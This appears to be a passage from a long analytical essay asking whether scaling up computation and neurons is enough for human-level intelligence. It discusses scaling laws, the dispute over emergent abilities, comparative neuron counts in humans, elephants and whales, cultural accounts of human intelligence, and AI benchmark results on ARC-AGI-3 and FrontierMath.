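Thompson and colleagues calculate that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in strength between programs. This probably overstates hardware's effect, because stronger programs usually ran on faster machines, and a simple comparison can't cleanly separate the effects of software and hardware. They also cite a study that found a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level even on a 1994 personal computer.

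Steady gains in strength can still look like a sudden breakthrough if people record only who wins. Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against Kasparov by four points to two, then won the 1997 match by three and a half to two and a half. The 1997 machine was about twice as fast. At Thompson and colleagues' rate, doubling the speed adds only 73 rating points, enough to raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50 to 60 per cent. IBM had also improved the program.

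More computation made Deep Blue better at chess but gave it no other skill. Language models, by contrast, improve at many different tasks as they get larger.

### How prediction error falls with scale

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, based on more than 400 language models:

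L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's average prediction error, called its loss. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody could predict text perfectly.
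- A and a determine how much error comes from having too few parameters, and how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for having too little data.

Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

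Suppose someone now builds a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. Training it takes about 100 times as much computation, and the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81.

The avoidable part of the error has therefore halved. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 14 per cent on average (geometric mean). A loss of 1.81 corresponds to about 16 per cent, and the floor of 1.69 to about 18 per cent.

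In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got a higher floor, 1.82, and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. They also pointed out that justifying the original paper's narrow margins of error would have taken over 600,000 experiments. With their numbers, 100 times the computation reduces Chinchilla's avoidable error to about 44 per cent of its original value, so the general pattern holds even though the constants changed. The constants also depend on the kind of text and how it is split into tokens.

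The advice people drew from the formula has also changed. Hoffmann's team recommended about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, which gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. But smaller models are cheaper to run after training, so companies often train them on far more tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as useful as training on new text, which somewhat eases the shortage of data.

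The formula also covers only training on text prediction. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, in which models often practise on artificial tasks and learn from rewards, have begun to use as much computation as text prediction, or more. The formula therefore doesn't apply to a growing share of what companies spend on training.

### Why lower error doesn't say which abilities appear

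The loss is an average over every token in a huge amount of text, most of which is unrelated to any given ability. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem. If a model raises the probability it gives these answers from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, it has learned to multiply, but its average loss falls by only about 0.00005, which is too little to see on a graph. The loss could fall a thousand times as much because the model had learned the style of legal contracts.

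So a company can predict the loss of its next model quite well without knowing what the model will be able to do. Real models always keep some avoidable error, and the formula doesn't show whether that error is spread thinly over all kinds of text or concentrated in the hard parts of physics. People sometimes argue that this doesn't matter in the long run, because anyone who could predict perfectly what a physicist would write next could do physics. That may be true of a perfect predictor, but it doesn't tell us what a model with some remaining error could do.

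### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) describe dozens of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters and 2 × 10^22 FLOPs of training, when their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data might lower it.

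Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers only when it had been trained with around 10^23 FLOPs. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved one with 68 billion.

In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the fault might lie in its design, which processed text in only one direction. Google's PaLM scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much training computation, so in this case scale was enough, although experts had reasonably thought it might not be.

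In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that an answer counts only if every step is right, and that mistakes are independent. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it gets the whole task right with probability 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, this rises to 0.99^10, or 90 per cent. With more steps, success comes later and over a narrower range:

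| Chance of getting each step right | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 80% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

So a model's accuracy on each step could improve steadily from 50 to 80 per cent while its score on the 100-step task stayed at zero. Small tests make this worse, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a 100-question test, and researchers may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

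"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models can result from how answers are scored. In tests of four GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition, performance improved smoothly with size when scoring counted the wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer. Even under the strict scoring, the smallest model did better than chance when tested on many more questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full marks or none on multiple-choice questions. The paper also shows that a harsh enough scoring method can make emergent abilities seem to appear in image networks.

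This argument is convincing for arithmetic, but it doesn't make the jumps unimportant. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with nine right digits out of ten, so strict scoring often measures what people care about. Even if an agent's reliability per step rises smoothly, it may still go fairly quickly from almost never finishing a long job to usually finishing it. Tracking per-step reliability gives people a chance to predict that change.

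Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts, which is a broader conclusion than his experiments support. A trained network can add four-digit numbers even though no single artificial neuron can, so the network's ability is emergent in the simple sense, even if it appeared gradually.

Wei and colleagues had already discussed scoring in their paper. They found that on six tasks the models' prediction error fell as they got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' account. But they didn't think strict scoring could fully explain the jumps, partly because similar ones occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

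Later evidence suggests some of the jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout their training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. Scores improved only after the training loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared when the researchers used continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct choice. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports jumps in continuous measures taken inside the models.

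Averaging over different questions can also hide progress. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) grouped test questions by difficulty. As models grew, they at first got better at easy questions and worse at hard ones, so the overall score barely changed. Performance on the easy questions then dipped. When it began to improve steadily, the overall score rose sharply. Wu and Lo used the two trends to predict when this rise would happen.

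The most detailed recent evidence comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026). *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* studied ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models of each size started from different random numbers. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability that a model gave to the correct next token stayed very low for much of its training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Because this probability is a smooth measure on a single token, Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic can't explain the jump.

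The jump happened at different times in different models. Some of the smallest never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. This variation would also explain why abilities seem to appear at unpredictable sizes. If the chance of learning a task rises gradually with size, but a company trains only one model of each size, its results will show a jump at a size that depends partly on luck.

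Baherwani and colleagues also found that the jump came when the network learned which positions in the text to draw information from. For the repetition task, some attention heads (the units that select these positions) learned to select the previous token, and others learned to locate the earlier copy of the sequence. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it, which recovered most of the improvement.

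The researchers then trained small networks on an artificial task in which each output is the parity of three of the 16 inputs, and the networks had to learn which three. The error stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped suddenly as a network found the right inputs for one output after another. When the researchers biased a network's attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

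These models are tiny by current standards, and each task in the main experiments was a single prompt, so larger models may behave differently. Even so, the results suggest that scale works partly by making training more likely to find a useful arrangement. The design still matters. Adding attention heads helped the small networks learn, but making each head bigger helped little beyond a certain size. A different kind of network, MLP-Mixer, learned the pattern in the parity task about ten times better than a transformer did.

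### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that researchers kept mistaking early success for progress towards human intelligence. He compared them to a person climbing a tree who claims to be getting closer to the moon. The climber can truthfully report steady progress all the way to the top, but cannot reach the moon by climbing trees.

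This describes the AI of his day well. Anyone who extrapolated from the first successes of the General Problem Solver, or later of expert systems, would have been badly wrong.

Defenders of scaling reply that the same basic approach has kept improving through increases in computation that would have stalled earlier methods. They add that larger models have repeatedly learned to do things that critics had cited as limits. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent results includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs.

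Continued gains are good evidence that scaling can go further than critics thought, but we would see the same gains if scaling eventually stopped short of human cognition. According to Wei and colleagues, scaling curves for prediction error have held over more than seven powers of ten. That is a good reason to expect them to hold for another one or two, but a much weaker reason to expect another seven. Lower error also doesn't reveal which abilities will follow, so error could keep falling as predicted without the system ever reaching human cognition.

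Dreyfus's comparison also has a weakness, because we know how far away the moon is and that trees don't grow that high, but we don't know how far current models are from human cognition or how far scaling can take them. The comparison is a fair warning against careless extrapolation. To show that scaling will fail, though, a critic has to identify something that scaling cannot supply.

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published book, Kriuk (2026) calls scale alone "a very long pier" rather than a bridge. He grants that large models cover an impressive range of tasks but objects that they can't change their own structure to suit a problem. A transformer with 70 billion parameters remains a transformer even when a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, would do better. This objection isn't very strong, because a language model with access to a computer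 can write a decision-tree program and run it. People don't rewire their whole brains for each new problem either, and they too use tools. Kriuk's stronger point is that large models still depend on people to choose their data, goals and training methods.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, makes a similar objection based on biology. Regions of the cortex differ in their layers and cell types, whereas a large transformer repeats one kind of block. Even in models that divide their parameters among many "experts", the experts usually have the same structure. Seol concludes that AI needs different structures for vision, hearing, memory and control. The anatomy shows that the brain uses varied parts, but not that every system with the same abilities must. Training can also make identical blocks do different jobs, as happened with the attention heads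 in Baherwani and colleagues' models.

### "Is scaling enough?"

Genewein and colleagues ask this question in *From AGI to ASI*. They mainly discuss the step from human-level AI to systems that outperform large organisations of people. This is a later stage than the one premise 4 covers, but much of their answer applies to both stages.

In principle, adding more computation could greatly extend a system's abilities. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, considers every environment that a program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run AIXI itself, but some programs approximate it and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. Like the theorems on universality, this guarantee has little practical value by itself, because the crudest versions need enormous increases in computation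 for each small improvement.

The same difficulty affects search in general. Many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, are NP-hard, and nobody knows a method for solving such problems that is both fast and always exact. If a program tries every combination of a series of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices. Genewein and colleagues say that giving brute-force search more computation fails in almost every realistic domain, even chess. Progress comes from using good rules of thumb and learned judgement to skip most of the possibilities. In 2006, for example, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip design, which no computer could have done by trying every route.

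This is a strong argument against relying on brute force, but a weaker one against scaling up systems that learn. Training is one way to acquire the judgement that makes search efficient, and larger models generally acquire more of it. Unaided people can't solve large NP-hard problems exactly either, so a machine would only have to find solutions about as good as theirs to match human abilities.

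Genewein and colleagues also argue that if a machine reaches human level, running millions of fast copies of it would be a dramatic change even if no copy was cleverer than a person. For them, the main question may therefore be whether companies can keep scaling for long enough. But this argument assumes that a human-level machine already exists, so it doesn't help show that scaling can produce one.

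Genewein and colleagues are more doubtful on that point. They report fairly broad agreement among researchers that today's approach, training a transformer on text and then training it further, is not sufficient for human-level AI. Models still need better working memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and more reliable decision-making in changing situations. Genewein and colleagues expect some of these to come from developing the current approach rather than replacing it. Researchers agree much less about how far the approach can go. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the limits of scaling as one of the main points in dispute. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach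 very different conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive.

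## Whether human intelligence came from a larger brain

Comparing animal brains is another way to test whether quantity is enough, because they vary enormously in size and at least one species, humans, can do algebra. In 1871 Charles Darwin called the difference between human and animal minds "one of degree and not of kind", but he thought it was large. Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd?*, quotes his remark that the gap would "still remain immense" even if people had improved an ape as much as they have improved the dog since it was a wolf.

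If Darwin was right, an ape's brain with enough extra neurons might think as ours does, and that would be good evidence that scaling up simple components can reproduce human cognition. If human intelligence also required a new kind of circuit, engineers may have to find an equivalent.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Brain size predicts cognitive ability poorly, since an African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. Humans rank first when brain size is compared with body size, but capuchin monkeys also rank above the great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel therefore proposed counting neurons instead.

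Her method is the one her group used for the human count described earlier. Researchers turn brain tissue into a uniform liquid and count the cell nuclei in small samples. If the samples average 1,000 nuclei per microlitre and there is half a litre of liquid, the tissue contained 500 million cells. If 40 per cent of the nuclei take up a stain that marks neurons, 200 million of those cells were neurons.

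These counts show that the number of neurons rises faster with brain size in some groups of mammals than in others. According to formulas in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025), a primate brain that is ten times heavier than another primate's has about 8.6 times as many neurons in its cortex. Among whales and their hoofed relatives, a brain ten times heavier has only about four times as many, because neurons are more thinly spread in larger brains.

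Humans seem to follow the primate pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and a ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons similar to that of other primates. However, the formula based on brain mass predicts 24.5 billion neurons in the human cortex, and the actual count is 16.3 billion, which is still about two and a half times as many as a chimpanzee has.

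There is also some dispute about proportions within the cortex. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex (the bulk of the cortex) in humans but 17 per cent in chimpanzees. *A Brain for Speech* concludes from more recent evidence that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other higher-order areas, while areas for basic sensing and movement changed less. So a brain that grows by a general rule can still end up with its parts in different proportions.

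### Elephants and whales

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that an African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but that 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex. If intelligence depended on the total, elephants would be much more intelligent than humans. Many of the extra cerebellar neurons may help to control the trunk, which has about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle, according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*.

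Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum best predicted cognitive ability. An elephant has about 256 billion such neurons and a human about 85 billion, so that proposal failed. She and her colleagues then favoured counting only cortical neurons. This revision is reasonable if the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons serve the trunk, but they made it after seeing the result, so it needed a new test.

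Whales provide one, but researchers disagree about the result:

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 37.2 billion (neocortex only) |
| Minke whale, older count | – | 12.8 billion |
| Minke whale, 2025 count | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 6 to 7 billion |
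| Baboon | 0.15 kg | 2.9 billion |

The pilot whale figure comes from Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*. They examined ten animals by stereology, counting cells in small, randomly placed samples under a microscope and scaling the counts up to the volume of the whole cortex. They concluded that these whales have almost twice as many neocortical neurons as people, so the number of neurons cannot explain why humans are cleverer than whales.

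Avelino-de-Souza, Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues instead dissolved half the brain of a minke whale. Their total of 3.2 billion neurons was a quarter of the earlier stereological count for minkes, and close to the 2.9 billion predicted by the formula for hoofed animals. They think the older studies took too few samples. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, using frames so small that many probably contained none.

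Small samples don't fully explain the gap, though. Chance alone should put an estimate from a random sample of 200 neurons off by only about 7 per cent, and the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. To get four times too many, the researchers would also have had to sample unusually crowded parts of the cortex or make some other systematic error. The newer method could also be wrong, because it counts every nucleus the neuron stain doesn't mark as some other kind of cell. If the stain had missed 9.6 billion neurons, they would be hard to notice among 133 billion other cells. The stain did mark 54 billion neurons in the same whale's cerebellum, so it worked in at least that part of the brain. The lower figure fits what is known about related animals, but it comes from one whale.

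If pilot whales have 37 billion cortical neurons, the rule that more cortical neurons mean more intelligence is almost certainly wrong, because it would rank them well above humans. If the lower counts are right, whales fall between monkeys and great apes, which is consistent with the rule. Even then, the rule works only for neurons in one part of the brain, so their arrangement matters as well as their number. The rule also assumes that a neuron does about as much in one species as in another. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that a minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites than a giraffe's, so they may receive and process less information.

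### The case for greater capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, defend Darwin's view without relying on a simple neuron count. By capacity they mean how much information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They think a genetic increase in this capacity, probably through more densely packed cortical neurons, was enough to produce all the distinctive human abilities. Theories that pick out one special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds, leave the rest unexplained, and humans also do better on tasks that need no special ability:

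| Task | Other species | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to pick the odd object out of three (90% correct) | Monkeys 3,508 trials, chimpanzees 2,208 | 203 trials at ages 3 to 5, 96 at age 6 |
| Learn to tell sequences apart (90% correct) | Macaques 400 trials | 30 trials |
| Repeat a series of locations | Baboons 3 or 4 locations | 6 locations |
| Find matching pairs of hidden cards | Chimpanzees and macaques struggle with fewer than 4 cards | 12 cards |

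More capacity could make a difference in kind because some patterns are visible only to a learner who can hold several items in mind. Nobody can tell from AB or ABA that the rule is "repeat AB", but ABAB makes it fairly obvious. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a program that looked for the shortest rule that would generate a sequence. For sequences shorter than four or five items, there was generally no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise it.

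Studies of child development provide more evidence. Children under about five usually fail the false-belief test, in which they predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. In children aged three to five, the ability to handle several relations at once accounted for 80 per cent of the age-related variation in scores, even though the tests of that ability did not involve other minds. In another study, a child and a bonobo learned language under similar conditions. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", but had trouble when asked to hand over two named objects.

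This is a good case that differences in memory and learning speed explain more than researchers often allow, but it is weaker as a complete explanation. Nobody has measured the capacity of a whole brain directly, so Cantlon and Piantadosi mostly infer it from the kinds of performance that capacity is supposed to explain. The number of trials an animal needs also depends on whether it understands what the experimenter wants. Children have played games with adults before, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that instruction accounts for some of the children's advantage.

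They also cite a theorem about computers whose memory grows with the length of the input. If the memory grows more slowly than a certain rate, the computer can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can handle, so recognising any others requires a jump in memory. But a brain's memory doesn't grow when it hears a longer sentence. Human and monkey brains both have a fixed, finite memory, so strictly speaking both fall below the theorem's threshold. Extra memory would let a brain handle longer or more deeply nested sentences, which is a difference in degree.

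Some of their other evidence comes from neural networks that gained new abilities as they grew. An argument from human evolution for scaling up machines would be circular if it relied on that evidence.

### Abilities that other animals may lack

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) makes the opposing claim that humans can reason about relations in a way that other animals cannot. Many animals can learn that two things look alike. The paper argues that only humans can work freely with the roles things play in a relation, such as cause and effect, regardless of what the things look like.

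The most relevant experiment here is relational matching. An animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and has to choose between BB and CD. Neither choice contains an A, so looking for a familiar shape doesn't help. The correct answer is BB, because its two shapes are related in the same way as those in AA.

In 2001 Joël Fagot and colleagues reported that two baboons had learned a version of this task with displays of 16 pictures. But the baboons may have just judged how varied each display looked. Sixteen different pictures have 4 bits of variety and 16 identical ones have 0, a large difference that an animal could notice without thinking about relations. With two pictures the difference is only 1 bit, so pairs are a much stricter test.

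Some animals have since passed stricter tests. In 2011 Fagot and Roger Thompson found that six of 29 baboons learned to match pairs, though only after thousands of trials. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that crows and their relatives have also succeeded, and that chimpanzees do much better after learning symbols for "same" and "different". Children under four also need a word like "same". These results make it unlikely that only humans can represent a relation between relations, but they don't explain why people do it so easily and with almost any subject. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that animals might do better if they had the experiences that prepare children for such tasks. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (Suddendorf, 2008) argues that the gap may also look sharper than it was because all the species between us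 and the apes are extinct.

In 2022, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed a different human speciality, the ability to store patterns as short mental programs made of symbols. A square, for example, might be stored as "draw a line, turn a right angle, and do this four times", while an irregular four-sided figure needs a longer description.

Their main evidence is a 2021 experiment by Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, in which people and baboons had to find the odd one out among six four-sided shapes. People found it much more easily when the other five were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. This was true of French adults, French kindergarten children and adults from the Himba people of Namibia, who had little or no formal schooling. The baboons had learned to find the odd picture in other sets, but regular shapes didn't make the task easier for them. An artificial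 network trained to recognise images predicted the baboons' mistakes fairly well, but predicting people's mistakes required adding properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

This is harder to explain by capacity alone, because humans and baboons both saw the same six shapes at once. Baboons might lack the memory needed to learn such properties, though. In 2025 Andreas Nieder's group reported that two carrion crows also found the odd shape more easily among regular figures. If other laboratories confirm this result, sensitivity to regular shapes is not unique to humans, but the result wouldn't show that crows use mental programs.

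Many linguists look to nested structure, in which one phrase can sit inside another, for the difference between humans and other animals. Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick argue that nested structure depends on a single operation, called Merge, which joins two elements into a unit that can then be joined to something else. In "Wendy ate marshmallows", Merge joins "ate" with "marshmallows", then joins the result with "Wendy". They think Merge appeared through one small genetic change.

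In 2004 Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser tested small monkeys called cotton-top tamarins on two patterns of syllables. The first alternated between a woman's voice and a man's, as in ABAB. The second had a run of syllables in one voice followed by an equal run in the other, as in AABB, which is the simplest pattern that nesting can produce. The monkeys noticed when a new sequence broke the first pattern but not when one broke the second, while people noticed both. However, a listener can recognise AABB by comparing the lengths of the two runs, so the test doesn't show that the human listeners used nesting.

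A later experiment used brackets because their pairs show which items belong together. Participants learned orders such as { } and then had to arrange a new combination. Nesting gives ( [ ] ), while other rules give orders such as ( [ ) ]. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who both worked on the experiment, report that American adults and children, and adults from an indigenous group in the Amazon, tended to use nesting. Macaques did so only with extra training, and in a later study crows did at least as well as the macaques. Human nesting also has limits, since few people can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of nesting. The evidence therefore suggests that humans strongly prefer nested patterns, not that other animals completely lack the ability to produce them. However, arranging four brackets is much simpler than using a language, and no animal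 has learned to build new sentences as freely as a young child.

### Culture and teaching

Another explanation places much of human intelligence outside the individual brain. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that people owe their success mainly to information shared within communities and passed down through generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) contrasts this shared information with "innate brainpower or raw computational capacities". Each generation can learn what earlier ones discovered and add to it, so nobody has to invent farming, writing and algebra alone.

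In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees. Both groups scored 68 per cent on tasks about space, quantity and physical causes. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing gesture, the children scored 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36. This suggests young children's main advantage is in learning from other people. The comparison was not entirely fair, though, because both groups watched human demonstrators.

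In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could build on what their members learned. They gave each group a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. At least two children reached the final stage in five of the eight groups. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did, and none of the capuchins. The children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards, and those who received more help got further. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the result to capacity, since the third stage requires a longer series of actions. Comparing children who work alone with children who can watch each other would help distinguish the two explanations.

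Group size can also matter. In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated design and at improving the simpler one, even though people in every group had the same kind of brain.

Archaeology supports the idea that culture can change a great deal while brains stay much the same. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* estimates that sequences of marks from early Europe required about as much information capacity as the oldest stage of proto-cuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing. Proto-cuneiform appeared about 5,500 years ago. If the estimate is right, people had the necessary capacity for tens of thousands of years before anyone developed writing.

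Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because an ape raised among people doesn't learn what a child learns. Some difference in the brain must let children learn more. Cantlon and Piantadosi consider their theory compatible with much of the cultural account, since a greater capacity for learning would help each generation absorb what the last one knew.

### What the extra neurons were added to

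Cantlon and Piantadosi give the most support to the claim that quantity is enough. If they are right, adding more of what an ape's brain already has was enough to produce human thought, with no special circuit for language or logic. If Penn's group, Dehaene's group or Chomsky and Berwick are right, a larger ape brain would still have lacked something needed for human thought. That would not undermine premise 2, because whatever humans gained is also made of neurons. Penn's group suggested that artificial networks built to keep track of roles and relations could help explain it. But anyone trying to build a thinking machine would have to design that mechanism or find a training method that produces it.

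The cultural account implies that a machine should not be compared with a single brain, because much of what an educated adult can do took many people thousands of years to work out. A machine that learns from human writing starts with many of the results, so it may need less ability of its own to match an educated person than to make the same discoveries from scratch. Quantity still matters on this account, but it includes the number of people who share ideas, and adding people helps only if they can learn from one another.

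All three accounts start from a brain that was already very capable. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which lived about six or seven million years ago, could almost certainly recognise objects, remember places, learn from rewards and use its hands skilfully. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that humans and other primates share a basic sense of quantity and the ability to sort things into categories and follow another's gaze. The brain layout behind these abilities took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Even if the human brain has changed since then only by growing, this shows only that growth can be enough once most of the layout is in place. Growth in a different part of the brain can have a very different result, as in the elephant, whose cerebellum has 250 billion neurons.

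## How far scaled-up machines now match human abilities

The most direct test of premise 4 is to give people and machines the same tasks. Good results support weak equivalence only for the kinds of task tested. A higher score is not always evidence for scaling up, because developers who give a new model more components may also train it differently, let it compute for longer before each answer, or provide tools such as a notebook.

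### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player chooses an action each turn and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it uses.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, set the human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. The foundation also says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, which probably describes people as a group. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that, for an earlier version of the test, between two and ten people tried each task, and at least two people solved each task in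 the final set.

The best model scored about 0.5 per cent in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another. The setups differ in their harness, the software that shows a model each turn and carries out its actions. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize tested Astra in both, with different limits on how much it reasoned:

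| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning helped a great deal, although Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the other harness, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The model was the same throughout, so the jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent came from better memory, not a larger model. OpenAI had found the same thing in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record let an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

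Which figure is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter may be closer to the conditions the human players had. A score can also reflect the intelligence of whoever wrote the harness. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with a hand-designed harness, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. This is less of a worry with the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for particular games.

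The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent came from better models, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of it came from size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which covers both more computation and new methods. Tools can also make up for size to some extent. ARC Prize gave its first 2026 prize for progress on these games to a small open model that played by writing and running programs.

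With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency for longer, but it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Unlike most human jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation.

### Research mathematics

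For FrontierMath Tier 4, mathematicians wrote research-level problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on a corrected version.

The human baseline is less clear than for the games. In 2025 Epoch AI invited about 40 mathematicians and strong students to try some easier FrontierMath problems in teams, with four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19 per cent. This is weak evidence of how a specialist would do on a Tier 4 problem in her own field with several weeks to spare, but no single mathematician is likely to solve nearly all the Tier 4 problems, because they come from so many fields.

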